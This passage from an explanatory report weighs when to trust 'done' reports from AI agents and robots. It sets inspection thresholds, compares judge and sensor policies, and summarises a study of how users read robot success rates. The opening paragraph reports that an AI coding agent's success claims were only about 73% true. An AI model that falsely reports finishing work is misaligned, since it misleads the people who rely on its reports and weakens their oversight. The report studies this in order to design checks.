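
Limits on time and tool calls also affect these counts. Opus in Claude Code made no claim in 21 attempts because it ran out of one or the other. With longer limits, it might have reported on every attempt. If it had done so at the same rates as in the attempts that ended with a claim, but completed no more tasks, about 63% of its success claims would have been true, compared with the measured 73%. The limits in the test should therefore match those in actual use.

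### Weighing a mistake against a check

Let C be the cost of inspecting a job and L the extra loss from accepting an unfinished one. If the inspection always finds the truth, accepting without a check is cheaper when

(1 − P)·L < C, or P > 1 − C/L

If opening the dishwasher to look takes a minute, and a missed failure adds ten minutes of cleaning up later, it makes sense to skip the check only when the report is more than 90% likely to be true. A report that is 95% likely to be true passes this threshold. One that is 66% likely to be true doesn't, even after a second judge has raised the figure to 87%. If a missed failure takes 200 minutes to put right, the threshold is 99.5%, and none of the systems discussed here comes close.

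A second judge can still save work by choosing which jobs a person inspects. The table compares three policies for the 343 success claims in the example, assuming that the judge costs nothing, that its errors are independent, and that each inspection takes the person one minute.

| Loss from a missed failure | Accept every claim | Inspect every claim | Inspect only claims that the judge rejects |
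|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 115 minutes | 343 minutes | 168 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 575 | 343 | 272 |
| 10 minutes | 1,150 | 343 | 402 |
| 100 minutes | 11,500 | 343 | 2,742 |

Inspecting every claim means 228 needless checks, but it still takes the least time overall once a missed failure wastes ten minutes. The judge is most useful when a mistake wastes less time than that but still enough to matter. That range narrows if the judge and the planner make some of the same errors.

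The table below shows how to respond to each kind of report once the test is complete.

| Report | Response |
|---|---|
| Success, with P above the threshold | Accept the work, but inspect a random sample |
| Success, with P below the threshold | Inspect the work or require evidence from a sensor |
| Failure | Treat the job as unfinished, and look before allowing a retry |
| No report | Make sure the robot has stopped, then inspect the scene |

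The random sample matters because f can change after a model update or a move to another room, and because the sample measures P directly. If 50 randomly chosen success claims all turn out to be true, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of success claims are false under those conditions.

### When to require a sensor or a person

A sensor is worth requiring when the camera can't show whether the job is done, such as whether a peg is fully in its hole. On recordings of contact-rich assembly, the best judge in *FailBench* scored 0.60. If it were right 60% of the time about both finished and unfinished jobs, its approval would raise the 66% claim only to 75%. To raise the same claim to 99%, a sensor would have to confirm about 98% of finished jobs and wrongly confirm no more than 2% of unfinished ones. A door switch might be that accurate about whether a door is shut, but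 it would be useless for checking whether every mug is inside.

A person should inspect the work when the request was ambiguous, because a sensor can't detect which mugs the user meant. A person should also inspect any new kind of job until a test has measured p, s and f for it. If a mistake could injure someone or do permanent damage, the check has to come before the dangerous step, such as putting a hot pan on a plastic tray, because the completion report only comes afterwards.

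For such jobs, a low measured f doesn't justify removing the check. After 300 failures with no false claims, f could still be just below 1%, and even one false claim may matter.

### How people read a robot's success rate

Owners also have to understand a robot's performance figures. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people without a robotics background interpret these figures in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11, mostly for incomplete or careless responses. Each participant considered 16 household tasks from published robot evaluations, such as moving a can of soup to the refrigerator.

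Before each task, participants received up to four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, a likely way for it to fail, the real success rate on a similar task, and a real failure from a similar task. They rated their confidence and then watched a video of the robot. The researchers chose at random whether the video showed a success or a failure, with the chance of a success set to the robot's real success rate.

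Higher success rates made participants more willing to let the robot do the task. But only the robot's own estimate significantly improved their predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. The average success rate was about 66%, so someone who always predicted success would have been right slightly more often. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. The estimates were also more accurate than a real robot's would be, because the researchers presented actual test results as estimates.

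When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, the average stated success rate was only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues suggest that people may be poorly calibrated. A robot with that success rate fails about one time in four, which is a lot when the task involves a full pan or a vase.

The stated rates were also less certain than they looked, because those for 11 of the 16 tasks each came from only five attempts. Four successes out of five is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 96%. Even five out of five is compatible with a true rate of 57%.

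Most participants found descriptions of likely failures (63%) and real failures from similar tasks (71%) useful, although the descriptions did not make them more comfortable with the robot. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf. One worried that a dropped can might damage a tiled floor, a risk that a success rate doesn't measure.

People in the study predicted whether a robot would succeed before it started, so the study doesn't show how they would react to a report of "done". Its results still suggest how to present such a report. "95% reliable" leaves out the size of the test and the kind of mistake to expect. An owner could do more with a message such as "54 of 57 earlier success claims on this job were true; in the other three, a mug was in front of the rack."
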